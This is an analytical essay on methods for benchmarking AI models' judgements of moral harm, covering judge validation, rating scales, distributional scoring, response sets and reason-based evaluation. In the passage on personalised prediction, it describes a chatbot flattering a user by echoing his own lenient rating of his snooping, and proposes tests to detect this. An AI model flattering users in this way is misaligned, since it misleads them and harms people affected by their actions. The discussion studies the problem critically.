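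kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (.868 − .804) / (1 − .804) ≈ .33

A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert on 82 of the 91, or 90%. That is higher agreement than the AI judge reached, although the kappa for a judge that always answered "harmful" would be 0.

For the second expert, agreement was 80.0% and kappa .39. When the researchers counted a dialogue as harmful only if both experts did, the figures were 77.9% and .34. Lee and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, and the judge caught more than 90% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful. But it was much worse at recognising safe ones, flagging as harmful five of the nine that the first expert considered safe and 14 of the 23 that the second did.

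Kappa depends on how common each label is, so kappas from datasets with different label mixtures are hard to compare, but that isn't the main problem here. If half the dialogues had been safe and the judge had made errors at the same rates as it did against the first expert's labels, agreement would have been only 68% and kappa about .36. These error rates are rough, though, because there were only nine safe dialogues.

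False alarms matter a great deal in this test because the system revises the client's strategy and tries again, up to five times, until the judge rates a conversation harmful enough to score a 2. Suppose a judge wrongly flagged 30% of safe conversations, independently each time. A counsellor that was safe in all five conversations would still have an 83% chance of at least one recorded failure. In the test, all eight counselling models, including some from 2026, were recorded as failing in more than 91% of cases. Many of these failures may be real, but the validation isn't good enough to establish how many.

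A second AI judge gives more reason for doubt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-rated the counsellors' replies, it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on whether a reply was harmful in 41% to 62% of cases, depending on the counsellor. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in how the counsellors behaved. That might explain why agreement varied between counsellors, but not why the judges disagreed so often, since both read the same replies.

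The experts' yes-or-no labels also can't show whether the levels above 2 mean anything. If the judge had swapped its 3s and 5s, agreement and kappa would be the same. Lee and colleagues report that experts who compared samples at levels 2, 3 and 4 found the higher-rated ones worse. That is encouraging, but validating a severity scale would require experts to rate many dialogues on it without knowing the judge's answers.

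### The choice of scale

Agreement can change with the grading scale, even when the model, items and raters stay the same. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six datasets, including MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios. Each rater scored every item on three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average scores and the models' average scores.

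| Scale | All 150 items | MoralChoice (25 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 | .891 |
| 0–10 | .805 | .843 |
| 0–100 | .840 | .857 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small and another scale did better on some datasets. We can be more confident that results from different scales aren't directly comparable. A model with an ICC of .86 on a 0–100 slider may be no worse than one with .89 on a 0–5 scale.

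The models' ratings of the moral scenarios hardly changed between scales once the researchers had converted them to a common range, so the drop on the 0-to-10 scale probably came mostly from the human raters. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale, while the six women were as consistent as before. With so few raters, this may be due to chance.

The study also shows that pooling tasks can hide low reliability on some of them. Across all 150 items, the models' average had a reliability of .944, close to the people's .957. But on a dataset of text summaries, the models' reliability was only .573, against .930 for the people. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". Tasks with clear answers produce most of the variation in the pooled data, so they largely determine the overall figure.

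Those reliabilities are for whole panels. On MoralChoice, the average of twelve people's ratings had a reliability of .949, which implies only about .61 for a single rater by the Spearman–Brown formula. A designer who saw the panel's reliability and then hired one rater per item would get much noisier reference values than expected.

The study also shows how average error can mislead. As a share of the 0 to 5 scale, the models' average error was slightly smaller for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, than for MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios (.085 against .095). Yet the ICC was only .517 for MT-Bench, against .891 for MoralChoice. When items all have similar scores, the average error can be small even if the models are poor at telling the items apart.

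### Leaving out the disputed items

Designers who want a higher ceiling can pay for more raters or drop the items that people disagree about. Dropping items is cheaper and usually raises the model's score as well. For instance, the model that rated 229 heroic, villainous and ordinary acts scored 90%, but it would have scored 98% if the researchers had left out the acts that people disagreed about.

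*Measuring Depression Severity* reports the same pattern for medical ratings. GPT-4o's kappa was .88 on the 22 notes that all three raters scored the same, and .79 on the 68 notes on which at least two of them agreed. The samples are small, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

Dropping disputed items also removes many items from the middle of the scale, where people have the most room to disagree. The remaining items tend to be the mildest and the most severe. As with the 30 moral scenarios, a model can then get a high correlation by telling the two ends apart.

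A filter with few raters also doesn't reliably find the disputed items. Suppose that 60% of a population would call an act severe and 40% would not. If five people label it, at least four will agree about 42% of the time, so a rule like the one behind ETHICS would often keep it. In about a fifth of those cases, the raters who agree will hold the minority view. The benchmark would then treat a divisive item as a clear one and mark the majority's answer wrong. If the designers calculate reliability from the same labels they used to select the items, they will also overestimate it, because they kept the items on which these particular raters happened to agree. They could avoid this bias by having new raters label the remaining items.

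If people disagree about an item because its wording is ambiguous, the designers can rewrite it or leave it out. But removing items that people understand and still disagree about changes what the score means. For example, a company that wants help moderating its website may find that a model matches people on 98% of clear cases, but it probably needed little help with those, and the test leaves out the kind of posts its moderators argue about.

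### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

A benchmark may fail to measure severity even if it has hundreds of raters, keeps every item and has a ceiling close to 1. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Unreliable ratings limit it, and it can be low even when the ratings are reliable.

The Texas outrage ratings, for example, have a ceiling of about .93 with twelve raters. But the ratings were no higher when the customer's injury was worse, so a model could reach that ceiling and learn almost nothing about harm.

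A benchmark score may not show that a model is judging something other than harm, because moral qualities tend to be correlated. Suppose that harm and wrongness correlate at .9 across a benchmark's items, and that three people rate the harm in each item, giving a ceiling of .79. A model that judged wrongness perfectly, instead of harm, would score about .9 × .79, or .71. Because that is close to the ceiling, its developers might reasonably think that it judged harm almost perfectly.

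Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that evaluations mainly test whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. A match is direct evidence that a model can predict human judgements, but only indirect evidence of ethical competence, because the model could be recognising familiar wording or tracking some other quality that usually accompanies the right answer.

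Designers can test for this with items in which an act's harm doesn't match its wickedness. The nurse who unknowingly gave a fatal injection from a mislabelled vial, for instance, did enormous harm but nothing wrong. A man who puts sugar in his neighbour's tea, thinking it is poison, does something terrible but causes no harm. If raters asked about harm score the sugar above the injection, the question needs rewriting. If only the model does so, it is probably rating wickedness, even if it scores well on the other items.

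## How can an AI be scored when several ratings are reasonable?

People who understand a question about harm, and answer only that question, may still give different ratings that all seem defensible. Scoring against a single gold label counts most of those ratings as wrong. To avoid this, benchmark designers can compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers, have the model predict what particular people would say, or ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable.

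### Comparing spreads of answers

In the case of the man who reads his partner's messages, the ten raters gave 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. To compare a model with all ten, we can ask it the question ten times, pair its lowest answer with the raters' lowest, its second lowest with their second lowest, and so on, and then average the gaps. The result is called the Wasserstein distance, and it is the smallest average distance we would have to move the model's answers to match the raters'.

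A model that always answers 55 is on average 25 points away from the raters. A model that answers 30 half the time and 80 half the time is on average only 6 points away if its 30s are compared with the lower five raters and its 80s with the upper five, because the gaps in each group are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10.

| Model's answers | Distance from the mean, 55 | Average distance from each rater | Distance between distributions |
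|---|---|---|---|
| Always 55 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Always 80 | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| 30 half the time, 80 half the time | 25 | 28 | 6 |

The last model comes joint last by the two rules we met earlier and wins easily by the new one.

But a user who asks this model once gets a 30 or an 80 by chance, which is a poor way to get moral advice. The model could instead describe the spread, for example by saying that about half of people would say 30 and half would say 80. Designers can score that description with the same distance. Scoring the description also prevents developers from improving the score just by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random. A higher temperature can bring the spread of the model's answers closer to people's without teaching it anything about the case.

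*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares distributions of yes-or-no judgements. The researchers collected 22,451 posts and their replies from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer scenarios in ETHICS. Because models may have memorised some of these threads and tend to side with the narrator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's language. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o-mini did not flag as resembling a forum post in any of three checks. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 per dilemma. The judgements are about whether the narrator was in the wrong, not how severe the harm was.

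Russo and colleagues asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. They then took the difference between the share of human verdicts and the share of model verdicts that the behaviour was acceptable. With verdicts coded as 0 and 1, this is the same distance as before. The GPT models did best, with an average difference of .25, followed by the Claude models at .28. Pooling the verdicts of all the models reduced the difference to .22, perhaps because the models disagree with each other and so their pooled verdicts vary more like those of a group of people.

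The models matched people well when more than 90% of people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the difference between model and human verdict rates rose to about .34 for the GPT models and .30 for the pooled verdicts. If people are evenly split, a difference of .34 means that a model gives the same verdict about 84 times in 100.

Some of this rise comes from the small number of judgements. With 32 human judgements and 32 model answers, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would differ by about .10 on average from an evenly split group, and by about .04 from a group in which 95% of people agree. Chance alone can't explain a difference of .30.

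The rise also doesn't show that the models get worse at judging hard cases. Even a model that always gave the majority's verdict would look less aligned as people disagreed more, because it would be .05 away from people when 95% of them agree and .45 away when 55% do.

A small difference on the contested dilemmas also doesn't show that a model understands them. A coin flip would beat every model on those dilemmas, with an average difference of about .10, but would do terribly on the ones people agree about. If the dilemmas were spread evenly from an even split to complete agreement, the coin flip's average difference across all of them would be about .26, almost level with the GPT models. Designers who report a distributional score should therefore also report a coin flip's score on the same items.

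Another difference is that the Reddit users judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings. To check the retellings, Russo and colleagues asked readers of each version about the narrator, the issue and the disputed act, and the answers agreed 86% to 92% of the time. But a retelling can keep these facts and still lose a whining tone that turned Reddit users against the narrator.

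The models' explanations were less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in both into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten, although nine of the ten were the same. The researchers then gave the models values to reason from, drawn at random according to how often people mentioned them on that topic, and this improved alignment by 64.3%. Since the values came from the same forum's comments, the gain shows that instructions can make a model resemble this community more closely. This is useful for simulating the community but doesn't make the model a better judge.

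### Predicting particular people

A model can match a distribution of ratings without identifying who gave which rating. For the messages case, it might produce the right mixture of 30s and 80s but fail to connect the 80s with people who care about betrayal. If designers want a model to make this connection, they can ask it to predict each person's rating.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system around such predictions. It learns from ratings by people in different groups to predict how each of them would judge a new item. The user chooses how many members of an imaginary jury should have particular characteristics. The system then draws matching raters, predicts their individual decisions and combines them. It repeats this with many fresh draws and reports the median of the juries' average decisions, with charts showing how the outcome arose.

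In the messages case, a jury of four people who would say 80 and two who would say 30 averages about 63, while a jury of two who would say 80 and four who would say 30 averages about 47. The system provides no way to tell which jury is right, but it requires whoever picks the jurors to choose the mix openly instead of letting it depend on who signs up for the task.

Designers can score predictions by withholding some of each rater's answers and measuring how far the model's predictions are from them, as the PluriHarms team did. The PluriHarms results suggest that a rater's own answers improve predictions much more than her demographic traits do. Similarly, when Russo and colleagues told models to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender, the models matched people no better than the GPT models did without these instructions. Gordon and colleagues use characteristics to choose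 the jurors, but they predict each juror's answer individually, so two women on a jury can still disagree.

Averaging a model's error over all raters can hide its failure to understand a minority of them. If its scores are off by 5 points for 90 raters and by 40 for the other 10, its average error is only 8.5. Designers who care about those 10 people need to report the model's error for them separately.

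Personalised prediction also has a more troubling use. Suppose the man in the messages case asks a chatbot how bad his snooping was. The chatbot correctly predicts from his earlier ratings that he would say 20, so it tells him 20. This answer is perfect as a prediction but useless to him, and his partner would have good reason to object to the reassurance.

Predicting the user's rating does no harm, and a good adviser would want to know that he thinks 20. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the prediction score as a target for what the model tells its users. Designers can discourage this by asking the model "What would this person say?" and "How bad was it?" separately. The first answer should change with the user. If the second also moves towards each user's view when the case is the same, the model is probably flattering them. Designers can also ask the model to predict someone else's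 rating, such as the partner's, which gives the user information he may not already have.

### Asking for every reasonable answer

Predicting the rating a person chose still treats that rating as her whole opinion, but she may have hesitated between two ratings that she thought were both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this hesitation matters when researchers test AI judges, such as the one that rated the AI counsellors. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting *response sets*, in which each rater marks every answer she considers reasonable.

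An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how a rater's opinion becomes data. The rater has a stable response set, which contains the answers she would consistently accept if she worked carefully. She may overlook one of these answers or accept another by mistake, so the set she reports can differ from the stable one. If the form allows only one answer, she has to pick one from her set.

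Let θ\* be the shares of raters with each stable response set. *E* is a table of the probabilities that raters with one stable set report another. *F* is a table of the probabilities that raters with a given reported set pick each single option. The shares of raters who pick each option are then

*O* = *F*(*E*θ\*)

Suppose a benchmark offers the levels mild, moderate and severe for the messages case. Half the raters consider mild and moderate reasonable, and the other half consider moderate and severe reasonable, so everyone accepts moderate. But a fifth of the second group would carelessly overlook moderate and report only severe. Multiplying θ\* by *E* gives 50% of raters reporting mild and moderate, 40% reporting moderate and severe, and 10% reporting only severe.

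Now the form demands one answer. Suppose that 80% of the people who hesitate between mild and moderate pick mild, and 75% of those who hesitate between moderate and severe pick severe. The final shares are:

- mild: .5 × .8 = 40%
- moderate: .5 × .2 + .4 × .25 = 20%
- severe: .4 × .75 + .1 = 40%

Moderate is the only level that every rater accepts, yet it is the least common answer. The same answers could have come from a group in which 40% accept only mild, 20% only moderate and 40% only severe.

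| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who pick this level | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Raters who accept it, if their ranges overlap | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Raters who accept it, if nobody hesitates | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't identify people's response sets from forced choices alone, even if nobody makes mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for every possible set. The ten original ratings have the same limitation. The numbers, from 20 to 90, would be the same whether all ten raters accepted 55 as a reasonable answer or all ten rejected it.

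The scoring method can then reverse which model looks better. Suppose one model always answers moderate and another always answers severe. The first matches 20% of the raters' forced choices and the second matches 40%. Guerdan and colleagues score against response sets instead. For each level, they subtract the share of the model's responses that accept it from the share of raters who accept it, then add up the squared differences. If the raters' ranges overlap so that all accept moderate and half accept each of the other two levels, the model that accepts only moderate gets an error of .5² + 0² + .5² = .5, and the model that accepts only severe gets .5² + 1² + .5² = 1.5.

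A model that accepted all three levels would also get an error of .5. To get a perfect score, it would have to accept mild and severe about half the time each, as people do. Raters who tick every box to finish quickly can cause a similar problem, because they make almost any answer seem reasonable. Designers can catch some of these raters by including items with obvious answers, such as a year of torture, and checking who ticks "mild".

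Guerdan and colleagues use a threshold, τ, to turn response sets into decisions. An option applies to an item if at least a share τ of raters include it in their sets. Suppose a company has a senior moderator review any case that at least half of raters would accept as severe. She would review the messages case if the raters' ranges overlap, but not if each rater would accept only one rating, even though the forced-choice data are the same in both situations.

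Guerdan and colleagues treat choosing the threshold τ as a policy decision. A children's website might act when only 20% of raters accept "severe", while a political debate site might require 70%. With overlapping ranges and a threshold of one half, all three levels apply to the messages case at once. The threshold determines what the company does with the case, but it does not establish how severe the harm is.

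### How much difference do response sets make?

In the published version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The tasks cover qualities such as the toxicity of comments and the factual consistency of summaries, and none of those described measures how severe a harm is. The aim was to find which judge a developer should use to filter a system's outputs or to estimate how many of them are toxic. Judges picked by standard validation, which relies on people's forced choices, did up to 31% worse at these jobs than judges picked with response sets. In an example from the paper's code repository, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, but the standard method ranked it fourth.

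The AI judges answered in both formats, but the existing human data contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume a probability, β, that someone who rejected a label in a forced choice would have accepted it if allowed to select more than one. They tried a range of values for β, based on how the AI judges behaved.

If 30% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0, then 30% accept the label. If β is .3, the share who accept it is .3 + .7 × .3, or 51%. With a threshold of one half, the comment therefore counts as toxic when β is .3 but not when β is 0, even though the forced choices are the same. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, their estimated values of β ranged from about .1 to .53, so two judges could choose different answers even if they found the same ones reasonable.

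The 31% is a maximum, not an average, and the test favours response sets. It counts a judge's decision as good if it matches the one that people's assumed response sets would produce, a standard that someone who trusts forced choices needn't accept. In the earlier version of the study, the best method for comparing forced-choice distributions did almost as well as response sets until β reached about .2 or .3. So designers may gain little from the extra work for items on which people rarely hesitate.

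The researchers' simulations suggest that about a hundred ratings in both formats are enough to estimate how people choose from their response sets. Designers can then use that estimate to correct the forced choices they already have. The correction assumes that everyone with the same response set picks from it in the same way, which may be false for severity. Among raters who hesitate between moderate and severe, strict ones may always pick severe and lenient ones moderate.

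The framework covers ratings chosen from a few separate options, not ratings on a slider from 0 to 100. For a slider, designers could ask each rater for the lowest and highest ratings she considers reasonable, but they would have to extend the framework's mathematics. A response set also doesn't show why a rater accepts more than one level. She may want to know more about the couple, find the word "severe" vague, or think that the harm is on a par with harms at each level.

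### Can a matching model be wrong?

A model that matches the distribution of ratings reproduces any mistake that most raters share. In a society where most people think a husband is entitled to beat his wife, 90% of raters might call the harm from one such beating mild and 10% might call it severe. A model that answers "mild" nine times in ten and "severe" otherwise would match that distribution perfectly, while a model that always answers "severe" would score about as badly as possible.

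The other methods don't help, because they also reward a model for reproducing the society's view of beating wives. A model that accurately predicts each rater will predict "mild" for most of them. If the raters who answered "mild" consider no other answer reasonable, "severe" fails any threshold above 10%.

Some machine learning researchers, known as *perspectivists*, offer a partial answer. Guerdan and colleagues, who place their own work in this tradition, describe its central idea as treating disagreement between raters as a meaningful signal throughout the training and testing of models. Barbara Plank's 2022 paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* questioned the habit of treating such disagreement as a problem to remove. Eve Fleisig and colleagues examined the movement's assumptions in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024).

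Perspectivists can defend keeping the full distribution of ratings without claiming that it is morally correct, because the usual alternative is worse. A gold label set by majority vote would record the beating as mild and delete the ratings of the 10% who disagreed, hiding both the mistake and the best evidence against it. If the benchmark keeps every rating, a later researcher can ask who those people were and may discover that most of them were wives.

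I find this a convincing reason to keep the ratings, but a much weaker reason to reward models for matching them. The wives' answers stay on record, but a model still loses points if it agrees with them more than one time in ten. Some minority views also don't deserve to be reproduced. If 10% of raters call a serious burn mild because they despise the victim's religion, a model that matches the distribution of ratings must also call the burn mild one time in ten.

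Perspectivists could answer that designers should remove ratings that express contempt and keep those that express a real difference in values. That seems right, but designers can't tell the two kinds apart from the distribution of ratings. In both examples, a tenth of the raters disagree with the rest, and we side with the minority in one and the majority in the other because of what we already believe about beatings and burns. If even the wives had learned to call the beating mild, there would be no disagreement for the benchmark to preserve.

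## Can moral judgement be evaluated by its reasons rather than its ratings?

One rater may call a serious burn mild because he despises the victim's religion, and another because she misread how deep the burn was. Their ratings are identical, but we could tell the two raters apart by their reasons. Some researchers want to evaluate AI models by examining how a model reaches a moral judgement as well as whether its verdict matches people's.

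Suppose a model gives a rating of 80 to the man who secretly reads his partner's messages. It may have recognised a betrayal, or it may have learned that stories containing the word "secretly" usually get high ratings. To find out, we could ask it about a man who secretly plans a birthday party for his partner. If it gives 80 again, it was probably responding to the word "secretly".

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a university where a co-author teaches, they recommend writing new test questions, because the famous dilemmas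 and commentary on them are already in models' training data. They also recommend repeating each question in different words and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Finally, they recommend varying the details of a story, including some that don't matter morally. For example, a lie to a spouse is usually less wrong if it is meant to hide a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

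These tests would help with what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments. A model that only imitates may judge one story well but fail when a detail changes. We can use the tests without deciding whether models have moral competence, a question that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as contested. If competence requires concern for other people, current models lack it whatever their scores.

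But someone has to decide which details are morally relevant. Haas and colleagues accept that morality varies between cultures and suggest that researchers may need different evaluations for different cultures.

### Replacing the right answer with a reasonable one

By mid-2025, researchers had rarely tested reasons in this way. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 52 compared models' judgements with some reference standard, 28 checked whether a model was consistent, and ten checked whether its verdicts were reasonable. In 33 papers, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, but they never investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

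Snoswell and colleagues think that, outside extreme cases, researchers should give up on ground truth in ethics. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and different ways of combining their judgements give different answers. The combined judgements can even contradict each other. Suppose three raters rank a burglary, a year of snooping and a public humiliation, from worst to least bad:

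- Rater 1: burglary, snooping, humiliation
- Rater 2: snooping, humiliation, burglary
- Rater 3: humiliation, burglary, snooping

Two of the three raters think the burglary is worse than the snooping, two think the snooping is worse than the humiliation, and two think the humiliation is worse than the burglary. A model that matched the majority on every pair would make circular judgements, even though each rater is consistent.

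Snoswell and colleagues would rather hold a model to the standards we hold each other to in a society where people disagree. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people who can't agree on the moral truth can still cooperate. We can cooperate with someone whose judgements we can predict, even if we don't share them.

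An acceptable range still needs limits. Almost everyone would exclude 5 out of 100 for a year of torture. Designers would find it much harder to decide whether 20 is acceptable for the messages case, where half the raters gave between 20 and 40 and might consider 90 the unreasonable answer. Setting a range takes less precision than setting a gold label, but designers need some moral standard for either.

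### Finding what matters in a messy story

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five tasks. The model has to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh their importance, explain why each one matters, combine them into a judgement, and recognise what further information it would need.

The researchers gave these tasks to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For their first experiment, they took 12 stories from published datasets and also collected answers from 22 members of the public. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers, choosing the better one for each task.

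No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and models did significantly better in 13 of the 30 comparisons. But the stories used words like "stole" and left out irrelevant details such as the weather, so much of what was morally relevant was already picked out for the models. The stories may also have been in the models' training data.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. They also added answers from professional philosophers. They analysed the choices of 586 new judges with the Bradley–Terry model, so we can use the resulting scores to calculate how often judges would prefer an AI model's list of relevant features to the public's.

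| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public at explaining reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues call the change a striking reversal and conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning.

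The change is modest, and the experiments differed in too many ways to show that hiding the features caused it. The second used different stories, which the models couldn't have memorised, and most of its judges lived in Britain instead of North America. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also helped to rewrite the stories. A better test would give the same judges answers to the same new stories, both with and without those features. The models are also old, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for assessing what current systems can do.

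The human answers had an advantage in both experiments because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each story but used the first answer each model gave. Where models did worse than humans, they therefore did worse than hand-picked human answers.

We also don't know how well the judges could recognise good moral reasoning. On average, about 73% of them chose the majority's answer, not much more than the 64% expected if eight people chose by tossing coins. They rated the philosophers no better than the public on any of the five tasks. This may be because philosophers are no better at them, or because people without philosophical training can't tell the difference.

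### Marking against experts' criteria

The benchmark in *MOREBENCH* (2025) relies on experts to say what good reasoning contains. In one of its 1,000 scenarios, a person wonders whether to force down a friend's unappetising meal. In another, an AI agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set.

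Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important to include, to −3, for something critically harmful. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. Ignoring the minus signs, the score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the weight of all the criteria. For the messages case, an expert might write:

- recognises that the man betrayed his partner's trust (+3)
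- considers that she never found out (+2)
- encourages him to continue (−3)

A reply that discusses trust, doesn't mention that she never found out and doesn't encourage him scores (3 + 3)/(3 + 2 + 3), or 75%. An empty reply scores 3/8, or 37.5%, because it doesn't encourage him either. In the real benchmark, negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the total weight, so an empty reply scores much lower.

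The researchers applied the criteria mainly to models' thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An AI judge decided whether each trace met each criterion. Averaged over 14 models, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those about integrating them logically. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 41.5%, but the individual models' results average 47.9%.) Larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones, and scores barely correlated with performance in mathematics or coding.

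Some of these scores may depend on how much of a model's reasoning its developer reveals. Developers of closed models generally release a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, and a summary can leave out a consideration the model weighed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for logic of all 14 models, at 26.9%. But it came first of 13 models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which scored models' responses against the same kind of criteria.

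MoReBench is meant to give credit for good reasoning whatever conclusion it reaches. As a check, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two groups of arguments scored .53 and .55 on average, and the paper concludes that the criteria favoured neither side.

The test can't show whether the criteria favour one conclusion, however, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random. Suppose that in every scenario an argument for one conclusion scored .70 on the criteria and an equally good argument for the other scored .40. Each group would argue for the favoured conclusion about half the time, so both would average about .55. The researchers would need to compare the two arguments within each scenario to find this bias.

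Even experts' good arguments score far below a perfect 1 on average. A model that misses many criteria may therefore be reasoning as well as an expert who isn't trying to mention everything.

Zhu and Lazar think the models scored low partly because of the criteria. (Lazar also co-wrote the papers by Kilov and by Snoswell.) The experts were told to write criteria that most good responses would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios against this requirement. Of these, 44% were rewritten to make them more general, and a second model reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same responses.

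Broader criteria are easier to meet, so the higher scores don't show that the new criteria are better. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can identify which moral considerations matter. The scores could also be close because the revised test is so easy that mediocre reasoning does about as well as good reasoning.

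The instructions don't settle which version is right, because they also required experts to make each criterion specific to the dilemma. We need a standard for reasons, as we did for ratings, to decide whether a model should get credit for telling the man that his snooping "could affect the relationship", or only for saying that he betrayed her trust.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's reasons with models' reasons. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people labelled each item, and seven models labelled all of them. For three of the five parts, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list.

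The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as most of the human raters on 88% to 89% of items, but their reasons differed more from the raters' reasons. In one item, a driver says he needn't pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. The three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), and the strongest models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0%).

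Stealing a car is wrong and also has nothing to do with paying the toll, but the form allowed only one answer to this question. Some of the apparent difference may therefore come from how people and models choose between two reasons they both accept.

When raters could tick several moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two parties' choices. They divided the number of principles both parties chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one person ticks harm and trust, and another ticks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3.

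| Average overlap in principles | Between people | Between the strongest models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | .420 | .687 | .350 |
| Duties and excuses | .265 | .478 | .235 |

The principles people cited overlapped with the models' only a little less than with other people's, so a model that never cited the same principles as a given person might still be within the normal human range. But the models did differ from people in particular ways. In the cases about duties, people cited promise-keeping most, and the models cited it much less often.

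All the human reasons came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. If they shared the work evenly, each provided a fifth of the human data, so one person's frequent use of the word "irrelevant" could have a large effect. Machidon and colleagues also chose the items themselves. Their results show that verdicts can match even when the stated reasons differ, but they give only a rough idea of how people in general explain their judgements.

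### Do people agree more about reasons?

Someone who favours scoring reasons could reply that people mostly agree about what matters and disagree about how much it matters. Both sides of a dispute about the messages might accept that betrayal is bad and that it is better if she suffers no distress. If so, experts could write uncontroversial criteria even for cases they would never agree how to rate.

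In Machidon and colleagues' study, pairs of people gave the same verdict 88% of the time, but their chosen principles overlapped by at most .42 on average. This is weaker evidence than we might expect that people disagree more about reasons than verdicts, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time if there were two verdicts, but only a tenth of the time if each picked one of ten principles. Raters also tick the principles that come to mind as important, so a rater who ticks only "harm" might readily agree that a broken promise mattered too, if someone asked her.

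MoReBench's experts agreed well (a kappa of .75) about whether a response met a criterion, but that is a different question from whether the criterion belonged on the list. Two people can agree that an essay never mentions God and disagree about whether it should have. In Shafiei and colleagues' dilemmas, raters agreed far more about who would benefit than about what to do, but who benefits is closer to a question of fact than to one of what matters morally.

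In a direct test, raters would get a complete list of considerations for each case. They would mark whether each one makes the harm more severe, less severe or neither, and then by how much. If they agreed on the direction but not the amount, the reply would be right, at least for those cases.

### Reasons don't fix the weight

Even complete agreement about the considerations would not settle how severe a harm is. Two models could meet the same criteria, and so get the same score for their reasons, even if one rates the messages case 20 because the partner felt nothing and the other rates it 85 because of the betrayal.

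The weights in MoReBench measure how important it is for a response to mention something, so they don't help in judging how severe a harm is. A criterion about the partner's trust could have a weight of +3 whether the betrayal made the harm slightly worse or much worse.

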